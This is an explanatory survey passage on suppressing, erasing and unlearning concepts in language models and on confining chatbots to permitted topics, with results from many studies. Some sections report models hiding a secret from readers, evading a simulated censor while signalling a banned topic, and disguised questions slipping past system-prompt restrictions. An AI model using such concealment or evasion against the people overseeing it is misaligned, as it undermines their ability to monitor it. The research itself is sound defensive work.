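All of these methods look for directions in a model that nobody trained to have clear ones. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, instead built the directions into the model. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model for text, and listed suppressing concepts without retraining among its uses (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). The model fills in a block of 64 blank positions, in any order, before moving on to the next block.

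To build the company's list of concepts, Madsen and colleagues first had language models tag millions of documents, then merged the tags into 33,732 named concepts, from broad themes such as politics to narrow topics such as ranked-choice ballot counting. Another program labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

People checked 100 of the concepts by looking at the most typical words for each. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the generated names as fitting the words slightly better than names other people had written. The list is therefore mostly meaningful, but an administrator should check a concept's entry before relying on it.

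The concept layer sits between the main network and the output. For every token, it estimates how active each named concept is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + unnamed concepts + remainder

Here k₁ is the activity of the first named concept and K₁ is its direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns in training. The unnamed concepts are 101,196 more directions that the model learns without labels. The remainder is what the concepts do not capture. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

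The training labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. The program therefore combines the model's estimates for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

p(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

Training pushes this probability towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. The model has to learn from these passage-level labels which tokens are about wine.

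### Why the contributions add up exactly

The logit of a token is the dot product of h with a list of numbers for that token, W. Since h is a sum, the logit is a sum as well:

logit = k₁(K₁ · W) + k₂(K₂ · W) + … + unnamed part + remainder part

In an invented example, the token " merlot" has a logit of 6.5. The concept "wine" is active at 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 5 with the token's vector, so it contributes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. "Italian cuisine" contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, the unnamed concepts 0.8 and the remainder 0.2. Deleting the contribution of "wine" leaves a logit of exactly 2.0. In an ordinary model, many layers may lie between a direction and the output, so an engineer can only estimate the effect of deleting a concept or measure it by running the model again.

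The arithmetic is exact, but the concept named "wine" may not contain all of the model's information about wine. Some of it may be in "Italian cuisine", in an unnamed concept or in the remainder. Madsen and colleagues also discuss the opposite problem, in which a "sports" concept encodes gender as well. Suppressing that concept would remove some information about gender along with sports.

In the version trained to follow instructions, the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the total size of the logit contributions. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, but an administrator can look up only the named ones. Training penalises overlap between the two groups, but the measured overlap rose from 1.55 before instruction training to 2.86 after it, so the groups are less separate in the version that people would use as a chatbot.

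### Suppression in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B suppresses a concept in two places. The program subtracts the concept's direction from the activations at all unfilled positions, in every layer from a chosen layer onwards. This is ordinary steering with a negative α, except that the direction is one the model itself uses. The program scales the strength by the largest effect the direction can have on any token's logit, which makes the strength comparable between concepts.

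The program then adjusts the logits directly. Let a be the dot product of a token's numbers with the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. For wine, tokens such as " merlot" have a positive a, unrelated tokens have an a near 0, and some tokens have a negative a. Subtracting s × a from every logit, where s sets the strength, lowers the logits of tokens with a positive a but raises those of tokens with a negative a. Madsen and colleagues show that, for the concept "academic and commercial publishing", this plain subtraction promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

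Their solution is to use the ReLU again:

new logit = old logit − s × max(0, a)

An invented example with s = 2 and only three possible tokens shows the difference:

| Token | Old logit | a | Old probability | Plain subtraction | With the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " merlot" | 4 | 2 | 72% | 1% | 5% |
| " water" | 3 | 0 | 27% | 27% | 91% |
| " breakpoints" | 0 | −2 | 1% | 72% | 5% |

Plain subtraction stops the model from predicting "merlot" as the drink in the raised glass, but makes it predict "breakpoints" instead. With the ReLU, most of the probability goes to "water". The probability of "breakpoints" still rises to 5%, but only because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

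The value of a depends only on the token and the concept, not on the context. The logit adjustment therefore works like a model-generated list of penalised tokens, much like the tokens CognacGen marks as forbidden, and ambiguous words such as "port" remain a problem. Only the effect of the subtraction from the activations can depend on context, because later layers process the changed activations together with the rest of the text.

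### How well does it work?

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates suppression with individual cases. In one, a prompt leads Steerling-8B to write instructions for explosive devices. The company traces the answer to the concepts behind it and then suppresses them. This is useful for diagnosing a failure, but individual cases don't show how often the model violates a restriction.

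Madsen and colleagues' steering benchmark measures how well the model expresses a concept that the program adds, rather than how well it suppresses one. A judge scored answers for 72 random concepts from 0 to 2. After the main training, steering scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. The team attributed this to the lack of injected directions in training, and added four short training phases that included them. The final base model scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

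These phases injected concepts only with positive strength, so the model practised responding to added concepts but not to subtracted ones. The improvement may therefore not carry over to suppression. For suppression, the concept score would be easy to reverse by subtracting it from 2, as Wu and colleagues did, but the requests would also have to invite the concept.

The design reduces general ability somewhat, though less than one might expect. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and behind Llama 3 8B (60.0%). The six models it was compared with used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. For most administrators, the bigger practical limitations are that they can't add the layer to a closed model they rent, and that a fixed list of concepts will not contain a company's secret merger.

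### Why one direction may not be enough

The aim of steering is to change what a model writes. Concept erasure, when applied to activations, has the stricter aim of making it impossible to tell from them whether the concept was there. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the altered activations. If the probe does no better than guessing, the erasure has worked against that type of probe.

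Linear methods remove the directions that a linear probe could use. One of them, LEACE, comes with a mathematical guarantee that no linear probe will succeed afterwards. A nonlinear probe still might, as an invented example with three numbers per activation shows:

| | Two texts about wine | Two other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1) | (−2, 1, −1) and (−2, −1, 1) |
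| After erasure | (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1) |

Before erasure, the first number alone identifies the wine texts, and the difference between the two averages is (4, 0, 0). Removing this direction sets the first number to 0. Both groups now average (0, 0, 0), and no linear probe can separate them. But multiplying the last two numbers gives 1 for the wine texts and −1 for the others, so a probe that can multiply still identifies every text correctly. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear and could use the same information.

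Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, address this with an autoencoder made of two networks. An encoder turns the activation x into a new list of numbers, z. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z and a label c, which states whether the concept was present. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c

The dependence term uses a statistical measure that is 0 only if z and c are independent, so it also covers nonlinear relationships. The reconstruction term preserves the other information in x, because the decoder can rebuild x perfectly from z and the label only if z contains everything in x apart from the concept.

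Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together are enough to erase a concept completely without losing other information. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the content. Wine isn't independent of food, France or vineyards, and when a concept is entangled with other content, no method can remove all of it and preserve everything else. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect independence.

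In the main experiment, researchers removed gender from the representations of short biographies while trying to keep the person's profession. With BERT, an older language model, a probe then identified gender only about 56% of the time, roughly chance level. Another probe, choosing among 28 professions, still identified the correct one 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it used the profession labels in training. With Llama 3.2 1B, profession accuracy was higher, at about 81%, but the gender probe was still right about 63% of the time.

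The same autoencoder can steer generated text. The program decodes z twice, once with the label "toxic" and once with "non-toxic", and adds the difference to the original activation:

new h = h + β × [decoded as non-toxic − decoded as toxic]

Unlike a fixed steering vector, this difference depends on the activation. With Qwen2.5 7B, the nonlinear method reduced average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074 at β = 1 and to 0.018 at β = 3. The stronger setting also made the text stray further from the prompt and raised its perplexity from 3.4 to 6.9. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the unmodified model. The best competing method had a higher perplexity, 7.7, at the same toxicity, but strong suppression with the nonlinear method still made the text noticeably less natural.

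Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe may detect information that the model never uses. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that an erasure has failed in practice. For an administrator, the violation rate of the generated text matters more than a probe's accuracy. But probes can give early warning, because an unusual request may still draw out information that ordinary requests don't.

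### Removing a concept from the weights

Unlearning would remove the need to intervene in each answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an algorithm adjusts a trained model's weights so that the model forgets one given set of texts and retains another. The ideal for comparison is a model trained from scratch without the first set.

Training such a model takes a lot of computing power. Pretraining Steerling-8B, which is small by current standards, took 320 graphics processors about 21 days. Somebody would also have to find every text about wine. Labels like those on Steerling's training passages could help, but they describe whole passages, so deleting everything labelled "wine" would also delete much about cooking, farming, chemistry and the Last Supper.

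Unlearning algorithms have the same problem with choosing what to retain. If the retained texts don't cover vinegar or grape farming, the procedure doesn't specifically protect the model's knowledge of them. A model that has forgotten wine also can't warn the alcohol clinic's patients about mixing it with a medicine, which the clinic needs it to do. Steering at least lets the clinic leave the concept in place for medical questions.

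Current methods may also not remove much knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning works by shifting the model's focus away from certain keywords in the prompt. A model might then fail to answer a question about Burgundy because it ignores the word "Burgundy", even though the knowledge remains in its weights.

Further training often brings the supposedly forgotten content back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which language models recovered forgotten answers after training on data without those answers. In a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, training on some of the forgotten facts also restored others that weren't in the training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of the effect to syntax. Harmless sentences can revive forgotten ones that have the same structure, even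 if they are on a different subject. One defence is to paraphrase the texts to be forgotten, so that the unlearning isn't tied to a particular sentence pattern.

Experiments on small neural networks help explain why erased concepts can return. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that evaluate logical clauses and whose workings researchers can inspect directly. Erasing a clause changed the weights only slightly, and training on unrelated clauses could undo the erasure. This training moved the weights almost parallel to the line between the erased network and the original one, which suggests that it partly reversed the erasure.

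*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, then kept training them without some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules. To test whether the networks had forgotten these rules, the researchers trained them on the full grammar again and counted the steps until the rules returned to nearly their normal frequency. After a short period of training without the rules, relearning them was much faster than learning them from scratch for most levels of the grammar. This advantage disappeared only after much longer training without the rules. If language models behave similarly, a chatbot that stops mentioning wine after a short round of training has probably learned to avoid the subject and could quickly start mentioning it again with further training.

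Retraining doesn't always fully restore what a model has unlearned. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retraining improved a model's scores no matter how much it had unlearned, but never to their original level. The scores fell furthest short when the model had unlearned 30% to 50% of its knowledge.

The risk of relearning matters most to a company that publishes its model's weights or keeps training the model on new data. An administrator who keeps the weights private and unchanged faces less risk, but users can still supply the concept in a prompt. If someone pastes in a review of a Burgundy and asks for a summary, even a model trained on no text about wine can copy the description from the review.

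## If the forbidden words are gone, is the concept gone?

A concept can get across without its usual words. In the party game Taboo, a player has to get their partners to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. For "wine", those might be "grape", "bottle", "glass", "red" and "drink". A player who says "The priest has some at Mass" has kept to the rules, and the partners will probably guess the answer at once.

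A language model can avoid a banned word and still express its meaning. In an example from *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B has to describe "ugly" without using "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". Its clue is "Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression." The model has replaced "displeasing" with "not pleasing", which a search for the banned word would miss.

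A good clue in the game Taboo conveys a concept without using the forbidden words, so it would violate an administrator's ban on the concept itself. Researchers can therefore use the game to measure how much of a concept remains after its words are banned. They can search a text for the forbidden words, then ask a reader what the text describes.

### The Taboo experiment

*Don't Say It!* reports both checks for 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game. Two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, described the target word on each card in at most 30 words. A description complied if it avoided the target word, the forbidden words, and any word with the same root as a forbidden word.

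The researchers forbade the words by listing them in an instruction, blocking them during decoding (with a static mask or by backtracking), or steering the model away from them. For steering, they gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by each forbidden word, and noted which sparse-autoencoder feature the word activated most. They then pushed the model's activations away from the average direction of these features. The steered model's prompt didn't list the forbidden words. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that complied.

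| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Instruction | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Static mask | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Backtracking | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Steering | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

(The paper also gives 56.7% for steering in one place.) Reasoning helped most with the instruction, probably because the model could compare a draft with the list before answering.

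When a decoding method failed, the model had nearly always output the target word, which neither the instruction nor the decoding methods forbade. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 12.9% of its unrestricted descriptions and in 17.5% of those written under either decoding method. With reasoning, the rate rose from 4.1% to 12.4% under backtracking. Blocking words related to a concept can thus make a model more likely to name the concept.

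The static mask also blocked many harmless words. The card for *accipicchia*, an Italian exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase *per la miseria*. The program treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as separate forbidden words and banned all 2,171 tokens that shared a beginning with them, including *larghezza* ("width"). The mask banned an average of 469 of the model's roughly 262,000 tokens per card, while backtracking banned none in advance. The compliance figures don't reflect this difference, because they count only forbidden words and leaked targets.

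### Could people still guess the word?

Eight people tried to guess 80 of the words from descriptions. They guessed correctly for 38.10% of the descriptions from the decoding methods, 31.03% of those from steering and 23.44% of those from the instruction. The researchers suggest that an instructed model becomes too cautious and leaves out useful information, while a model blocked during decoding has to find a precise paraphrase.

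The samples are too small to establish this order. The percentages come from 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. If decoding and instruction were equally good, a gap at least this large between them would still occur about 7% of the time. Gemma and gpt-oss-20b also guessed the words, and both guessed correctly least often from Gemma's instructed descriptions, which supports the order a little.

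Most descriptions led the reader to a wrong guess, but some were simply bad descriptions, so the wrong guesses don't show that the word ban usually removed the concept. The researchers flagged 25 of 160 as inappropriate, including two for semolina, one describing a hard bump on the skin and the other a salty drop of liquid. When people wrote the clues, other people guessed 85% of the words. They guessed 95% when the clues were spoken and players could refine them as they went along. A skilled writer can therefore convey a concept under the same ban much more often than these two small models did. The study also collected clues from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only for ten cards, and only the small models tried to guess from them.

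As a side effect of steering, 13 of the 29 steered descriptions in the human test switched out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish. The compliance check looked for Italian words and roots, so an English translation of a forbidden word could pass. Steering's compliance rate of about 56% may therefore be too high.

### Does a ban keep the concept active inside the model?

Other researchers have looked for the forbidden concept in the model's activations. They often draw on the psychological finding that telling people not to think about a white bear can make them think of it more often. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports a similar rebound in language models immediately after a ban. The rebound was stronger when a long or related text followed the ban, while repetitive text helped the models suppress the concept.

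Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a concept stays active inside a model that avoids naming it. A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might never write "knife" but still tend to mention chopping boards. The researchers wrote 136 requests across 17 concept categories, including weapons, self-harm, politics and religion, and made five versions of each, for a total of 680 prompts. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B.

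For each concept, they trained a linear probe on activations from texts with and without it:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, and training adjusts w and b so that the score is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it isn't. The table gives the probe's average score at layer 1, using activations averaged over all tokens. It also shows how often the outputs named the concept and how similar they were to it in meaning.

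| Added to "Describe an arctic environment." | Probe score | Outputs naming the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.160 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| "Include white bear in the description." | 0.761 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| "Do not mention white bear." | 0.792 | 0% | 0.284 |
| A ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" | 0.664 | 0% | 0.282 |
| "Do not mention flowers." | not reported | 12.3% | 0.299 |

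The probe scores are at least as high when a concept is banned as when it is requested, but the wording of the instruction may raise them. The average includes the instruction's tokens, and "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear". A model that reads these words has to represent them, whatever it does afterwards.

The study's figures support this simpler explanation. When Ramnauth and Scassellati used only the tokens that name the concept, the probe scored 0.802 at layer 0 for both the ban and the request. Layer 0 is presumably the list of numbers that represents each token as it enters the model, since they count 33 layers in a model that has 32. The probe could therefore detect the concept before the model had computed anything, so its score there doesn't show how the model handles a ban.

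Another test probed only the last token. At layer 3, the ban scored 0.667, the plain request 0.389, and the prompt that asked for a white bear only 0.366. Since asking for the bear lowered the score, the probe is probably responding to something else, such as position. In the example prompts, "white bear" comes right before the final full stop in the ban, but in the middle of the sentence that asks for it. The effect of the ban also faded in deeper layers.

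The indirect ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" was meant to rule out the effect of naming the concept. The result, which also held for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, shows that the probe responds to more than the words "white bear". But the phrase still describes a white bear, so the concept is still in the prompt. A stricter control would mention the bear in passing without forbidding it, for example "My sister likes white bears. Describe an arctic environment." If the probe scored just as high, the ban itself would not be keeping the concept active.

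### Attention and the missing violations

Ramnauth and Scassellati expected a ban to make the model attend more to the tokens that name the concept. On average it attended to them slightly less, giving them about 1.0% of its attention under a ban compared with 1.2% when asked to include the concept. Each layer divides its attention among many units called heads, and some heads attended to these tokens more under the ban. The largest increase, in a head in layer 14, was 6.8 percentage points. The model has about a thousand heads, so the largest difference was bound to look impressive, though this one was consistent across prompts. The extra attention may help the model obey the ban, since a model has to use an instruction to follow it.

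The table shows 0% naming rates for both bans because the researchers excluded outputs that named the concept from their analysis of the bans, so these rates aren't evidence that the bans always worked. The direct ban has 375 outputs and the indirect ban 380, while the other conditions have 408 each. If all the missing outputs were violations, the true rates were about 8% and 7%, not far below the 10% for requests without a ban. The model didn't follow the opposite instruction reliably either, since it named the concept in only 48.3% of outputs when told to include it.

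Outputs under the direct ban were slightly more similar to the forbidden concept than outputs without it (Δ = 0.012). The average difference was about a quarter of the usual spread of such differences (d = 0.23). Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much. Telling the model not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers, produced outputs about 0.0115 more similar to the concept than the direct ban did. Part of the shift may therefore come from adding any ban.

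The study excluded outputs that named the concept, but only under the direct and indirect bans, which complicates both comparisons. Excluding them from every condition would probably widen the gap between the ban and the plain request, and could narrow or reverse the gap between the two kinds of ban. The evidence for a shift in meaning is therefore weak, but the shift could be larger than the study reports.

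When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care, so a reader could easily work out the subject.

In most of Ramnauth and Scassellati's comparisons, probe scores for a concept were highest when the prompt asked for it, somewhat lower when the prompt banned it, and by far the lowest when the prompt left it out. They don't claim that banning a concept generally makes it more active than asking for it. They also acknowledge that their results don't show whether the activity that remains under a ban affects what the model writes.

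### Looking at the tokens the model writes

Measuring activations on the model's answer avoids some of these problems. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models copied out an unrelated sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about a word such as "aquariums". The researchers measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched the direction for that word, compared with the directions for other words.

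The match was closer when models were told to think about the word, but most still represented it more strongly than other words when told not to. In the older Claude 3 models, some of this activity remained in the last layer, which produces the logits, while in Claude Opus 4.1 it had disappeared by that layer. A newer model may therefore represent a forbidden concept in its middle layers without the concept affecting the next token.

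A concept may also be active too weakly to affect the output. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (*Did I See It or Think It?*, 2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image and added a vector representing an object to its activations as it answered. When the vector was a tenth as long as the activation, the model never reported seeing the object. At two tenths, it reported the object in 22.7% of trials, and at four tenths, in 51%. This is stronger causal evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect. But they chose the vector's strength, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly an ordinary ban activates a concept.

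### What readers can work out

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether a forbidden concept affects a text enough for a reader to notice. They gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and told them not to mention or hint at it. The models then wrote a short story on any subject. A second copy of the same model read two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word as its secret. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

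None of the stories contained the secret word. But when the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds an old stringed instrument and draws a bow across it. The researchers also tried a stronger instruction to avoid any themes, images or words associated with the secret. The table shows how often the reader picked the right story.

| Writer and reader | Told not to mention or hint | Told to avoid all associations |
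|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score well below 50% also reveals something about the secret. The story written to hide the word seemed less related to it than the other story did, so a reader who knew this could reverse the answer. When told to hide "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Sonnet set ten or eleven of its fifteen avoidance stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse".

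The stronger instruction still made the secret harder to name without a list of options. Given up to 20 attempts, readers named it for 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. This would help an administrator who doesn't want children to think of wine, but it might not help a company hiding a merger, because someone who already suspects the merger could notice what the company's chatbot avoids.

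The secret was unrelated to the requested story, so it influenced the text only because it was in the prompt. Telling the models not to reveal it reduced this influence in most of them. Without that instruction, readers matched nearly every story to its secret for four of the five models tested, but the score for Opus was 78% with or without the instruction. This is better evidence than the probe scores that a ban can introduce a concept into a text, because the effect appears in the text itself.

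The result depends on the task and the model. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't leak detectably, while a 70-billion-parameter version scored 84%. The 420 judgements for each model come from pairing only 15 secret words, so they aren't fully independent. All the readers were models told to look for a secret, and people with no reason to suspect a secret would probably notice less.

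### One story, two readers

Writers under censorship have often tried to reach their readers while getting past the censor. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tests whether models can do this in a game called The Aesopian Author. A model plays a writer in an invented state that bans one topic and celebrates another. In one of the 20 settings, a steam-powered empire celebrates its machines and bans writing about factory workers made ill by pollution.

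The writer has up to ten chances to publish a story. Two readers, a critic and a state inquisitor, each decide whether the story is about the banned topic or the celebrated one. The critic has read all the writer's earlier stories, while the inquisitor knows the writer's official profile and keeps a record of past verdicts. The writer succeeds if the critic sees the banned topic and the inquisitor sees the celebrated one. If both see the banned topic, the writer gets a strike, and three strikes end the game.

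Gemini 2.5 Pro played both readers, so any difference between their verdicts came from their roles and information, or from chance. The table gives the average number of stories per game. The control writer, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, was told to write only propaganda.

| Writer | Only the critic saw the banned topic | Both saw it | Both saw the celebrated topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.40 | 0.30 | 8.35 |
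| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 2.90 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.20 | 1.30 | 5.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.30 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| GPT-5 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 5.15 |

Even GPT-5 succeeded only about twice per game, and never with a story. It wrote neutral-sounding manuals, for example, which the inquisitor accepted and the critic read as parody. The other models often made the banned topic too obvious. The critic also sometimes saw the banned topic in the control writer's plain propaganda, which shows that readers can find a topic the writer didn't intend.

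The inquisitor's beliefs about the writer strongly affected the results. GPT-5 averaged 3.67 successes when its profile described a loyal writer and none when the profile described a suspect one. Each model played only 20 games, with no human readers. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at hiding a topic.

Whether a reader recognises a concept also depends on what the reader is asked. In another test, Ahuja and colleagues had models read stories that retold 27 historical events as science fiction or fantasy, without naming the people or places. GPT-5 recognised the event in 61.5% of cases when asked for a critic's analysis, and in 93.0% when asked, as a historian, whether the story alluded to a real event. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 8.1% and 48.9%. Anyone testing whether readers can infer a concept therefore has to specify who the readers are, what they know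 and what they are asked to look for.

### Three senses of "gone"

These experiments measure the absence of a concept in three different senses:

| The concept is gone if | Studies that measure this |
|---|---|
| the text contains none of the forbidden words | *Don't Say It!* (compliance), Ramnauth and Scassellati (naming rates), Holtzman and West (search for the secret word) |
| a reader can't infer it from the text | *Don't Say It!* (guesses by people and models), Holtzman and West (matching and guessing by models), Ahuja and colleagues (verdicts of the critic and the inquisitor) |
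| the model doesn't represent it internally | Ramnauth and Scassellati (probes), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (activations on the answer) |

The similarity scores in the white-bear study don't fit neatly into any of these. They estimate how close a text is to a concept, but a text about grapes could score high for wine without making anyone think of it.

A string search is enough for the publisher who objects only to a company's name. The alcohol clinic needs answers in which its patients won't find any reference to wine, so it should test the chatbot's answers on people like its patients. Whether the model represents wine internally matters much less to the clinic, because a chatbot has to represent wine to recognise a question about it, and this does no harm if the answer is about something else.

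If a chatbot must keep a merger secret, its answers need the strictest test, with a reader who already suspects the merger and can compare many answers. If the chatbot can do its job without information about the merger, the company should leave that information out of the prompt. A model that was never given the information can't reveal the merger by hinting at it or by conspicuously avoiding it.

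## Can a model be confined to a list of permitted topics?

A dental practice might want an assistant that only books appointments. The practice can describe that job in a few lines, but it can't list everything the assistant should refuse. Administrators usually put the list of permitted topics in the system prompt, along with a standard reply to all other requests. They can also use a checker to screen requests and answers, or train the model to refuse anything outside its job.

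### Twenty-one assistants and 3,351 exam questions

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well system prompts confine 20 open models to permitted topics. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt describes what the assistant may and may not do, gives a fallback reply and shows examples of good answers and refusals.

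Each assistant received 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers asked the off-topic questions both directly, such as by giving the medical scheduler a maths problem, and in disguise. For the disguised version, another language model reworded the question to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping the same answer. All the questions also had Chinese and Hindi versions.

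The score combines A, the percentage of on-topic questions that the assistant accepts, with R, the average of its refusal rates for direct and disguised questions:

score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

In English, Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of on-topic questions. It refused 99.32% of direct off-topic questions and 28.70% of disguised ones, so its average refusal rate, R, is (99.32 + 28.70) ÷ 2 = 64.01. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and R, which is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

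Under this formula, a harmonic mean, an assistant that answered every disguised question but made no other mistakes would still score 67. The table therefore gives the separate rates for some of the models in English.

| Model | On-topic accepted | Direct refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
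| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

The best closed models, all from 2025, scored far higher than the open ones. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to its permitted topics. Lei and colleagues got a coding question past GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by rewording it further.

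Reasoning before answering had very different effects on similar models. It raised Qwen-3 30B's score from 65.1 to 88.6, the best result of any open model, but lowered Qwen-3 32B's from 71.6 to 34.2. Refusal rates also varied by language. Qwen-3 235B refused 39.6% of disguised questions in Chinese and 61.6% in Hindi, perhaps because translation weakened the disguise.

One failure also made others more likely. As the human-resources helper, Llama 3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of direct questions and 68.9% of disguised ones. Once it had answered a disguised question, it refused only 53.0% of the direct questions and 2.8% of the disguised ones that followed. If a checker detects such an answer, deleting the exchange from the conversation before the model continues may therefore help.

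### Reminding the model of its job

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after the user's question. In one version, they told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. In the other, they asked it to rewrite the question in its shortest form before responding, which should remove the disguise. The table shows the English scores.

| Model | No reminder | Focus on the system prompt | Shorten the question |
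|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.9 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 71.4 | 83.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.9 | 51.2 | 57.5 |

A single sentence telling the model to forget the text above raised Llama's score by 41 points and barely affected its on-topic answers. The same sentence cut Gemma's acceptance of on-topic questions from 74% to 37%, and that of Mistral 24B in Hindi from 67% to 19%, which may be because it led the models to disregard valid questions. Such reminders are easy to try, but an administrator should test them with on-topic questions in every language that users write in.

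Steering helped less. Lei and colleagues compared activations under the normal system prompt and an inverted one, then steered three models along the difference. Scores rose by 3 to 17 points after a search for the best layer and strength, but the bank helper built on Ministral 8B still refused only 6% of disguised questions. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports better results for models that take both images and text. Models steered with its method refused out-of-scope questions more often than fine-tuned models (those trained further on examples) in 41 of 48 comparisons, though the fine-tuning used only 200 examples.

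### A checker with a permitted list

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate checker that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. The checker is a language model that reads each request, and later each answer, together with a description of what the assistant is for. It outputs a single token meaning "allow" or "block".

To test the checker, Pal and colleagues built a set of about 2,000 messages for four assistants, which handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The hardest off-topic requests are those suited to another assistant, such as a hotel booking request sent to the banking assistant. The table shows how the checker performed with different descriptions.

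| What the checker received | Off-topic messages caught | Attacks caught | Permitted messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
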